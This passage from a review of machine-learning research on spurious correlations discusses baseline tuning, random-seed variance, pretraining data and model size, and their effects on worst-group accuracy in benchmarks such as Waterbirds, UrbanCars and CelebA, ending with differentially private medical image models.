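The baseline score also depends on tuning, as the different scores for ordinary training in earlier sections showed. Yet many papers copy their baseline scores from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues, for example, copied the competing methods' scores in ProME's main comparison from papers that each used their own protocol, and used equal settings only in smaller follow-up tests.

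Pretraining also affects these comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that networks pretrained with labels usually had better worst-group accuracy than networks pretrained without them. Alloula and colleagues found that the effect of rebalancing depends on how far apart the groups lie in the starting network's features, so the choice of network can change which remedy works. A ranking of methods obtained with one pretrained network may therefore not hold for another.

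Few studies repeat their experiments often enough to distinguish methods that perform similarly. Yang and colleagues trained each final model with three random seeds. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 4.7 points. If another method varied as much over three runs, it would need to lead by about 11 points to be significantly better at the 5% level. Yang and colleagues also reused the settings from a single search for these runs, so their standard deviations don't include variation between searches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included that variation by repeating the search as well.

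Finally, most benchmarks have one known spurious feature, so researchers can label it, tune for it and stop when the model no longer relies on it. Real images are rarely limited to one known spurious feature. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to look for differences between hospitals in the cancer data, but it picked out a black bar across a few images, all of the same class. They had no labels for the bar, so they could not measure whether any of the corrections made the network rely on it more.

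### Do larger pretrained models narrow the gaps?

More pretraining data seems to help weak groups more reliably than a larger network does. Yang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection, a larger version of it, and a still larger dataset, and found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with the size of the dataset. The comparison of 194 image-text models by Sarridis and colleagues, described earlier, also supports this.

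Their breakdown of UrbanCars suggests a reason. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size, or by amount of training data, matches their ranking by accuracy.

| Images | Model size | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both fit the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

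Larger models were more reliably accurate when the surroundings helped, but this pattern was much weaker when the surroundings were misleading. Larger training sets were associated with higher accuracy in every row. These are correlations among models that also differ in other ways, so they do not prove that adding data to a given model would help. Even on CelebA, where only one feature misleads, the larger of two models that differed only in size did worse on the worst group in 16 of 26 comparisons, though the average drop was only 0.6 points. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the trend could change at larger sizes.

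A good general score doesn't show how well a model does on each group, so the groups have to be tested directly. Three of the models had ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0%, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Only six models were among the best 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars.

The subject of the pretraining data can matter as well as the amount. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares starting points for medical image models trained under differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one patient. Under strict privacy settings, the average AUC for the worst patient group was 0.498, no better than chance, for networks that started from random weights. It was 0.613 after pretraining on ImageNet and 0.782 after pretraining on images from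 the same medical domain. The random start had the narrowest gap between age groups, at 3.6 points compared with 4.4 for the medical start, because it performed poorly for all of them.
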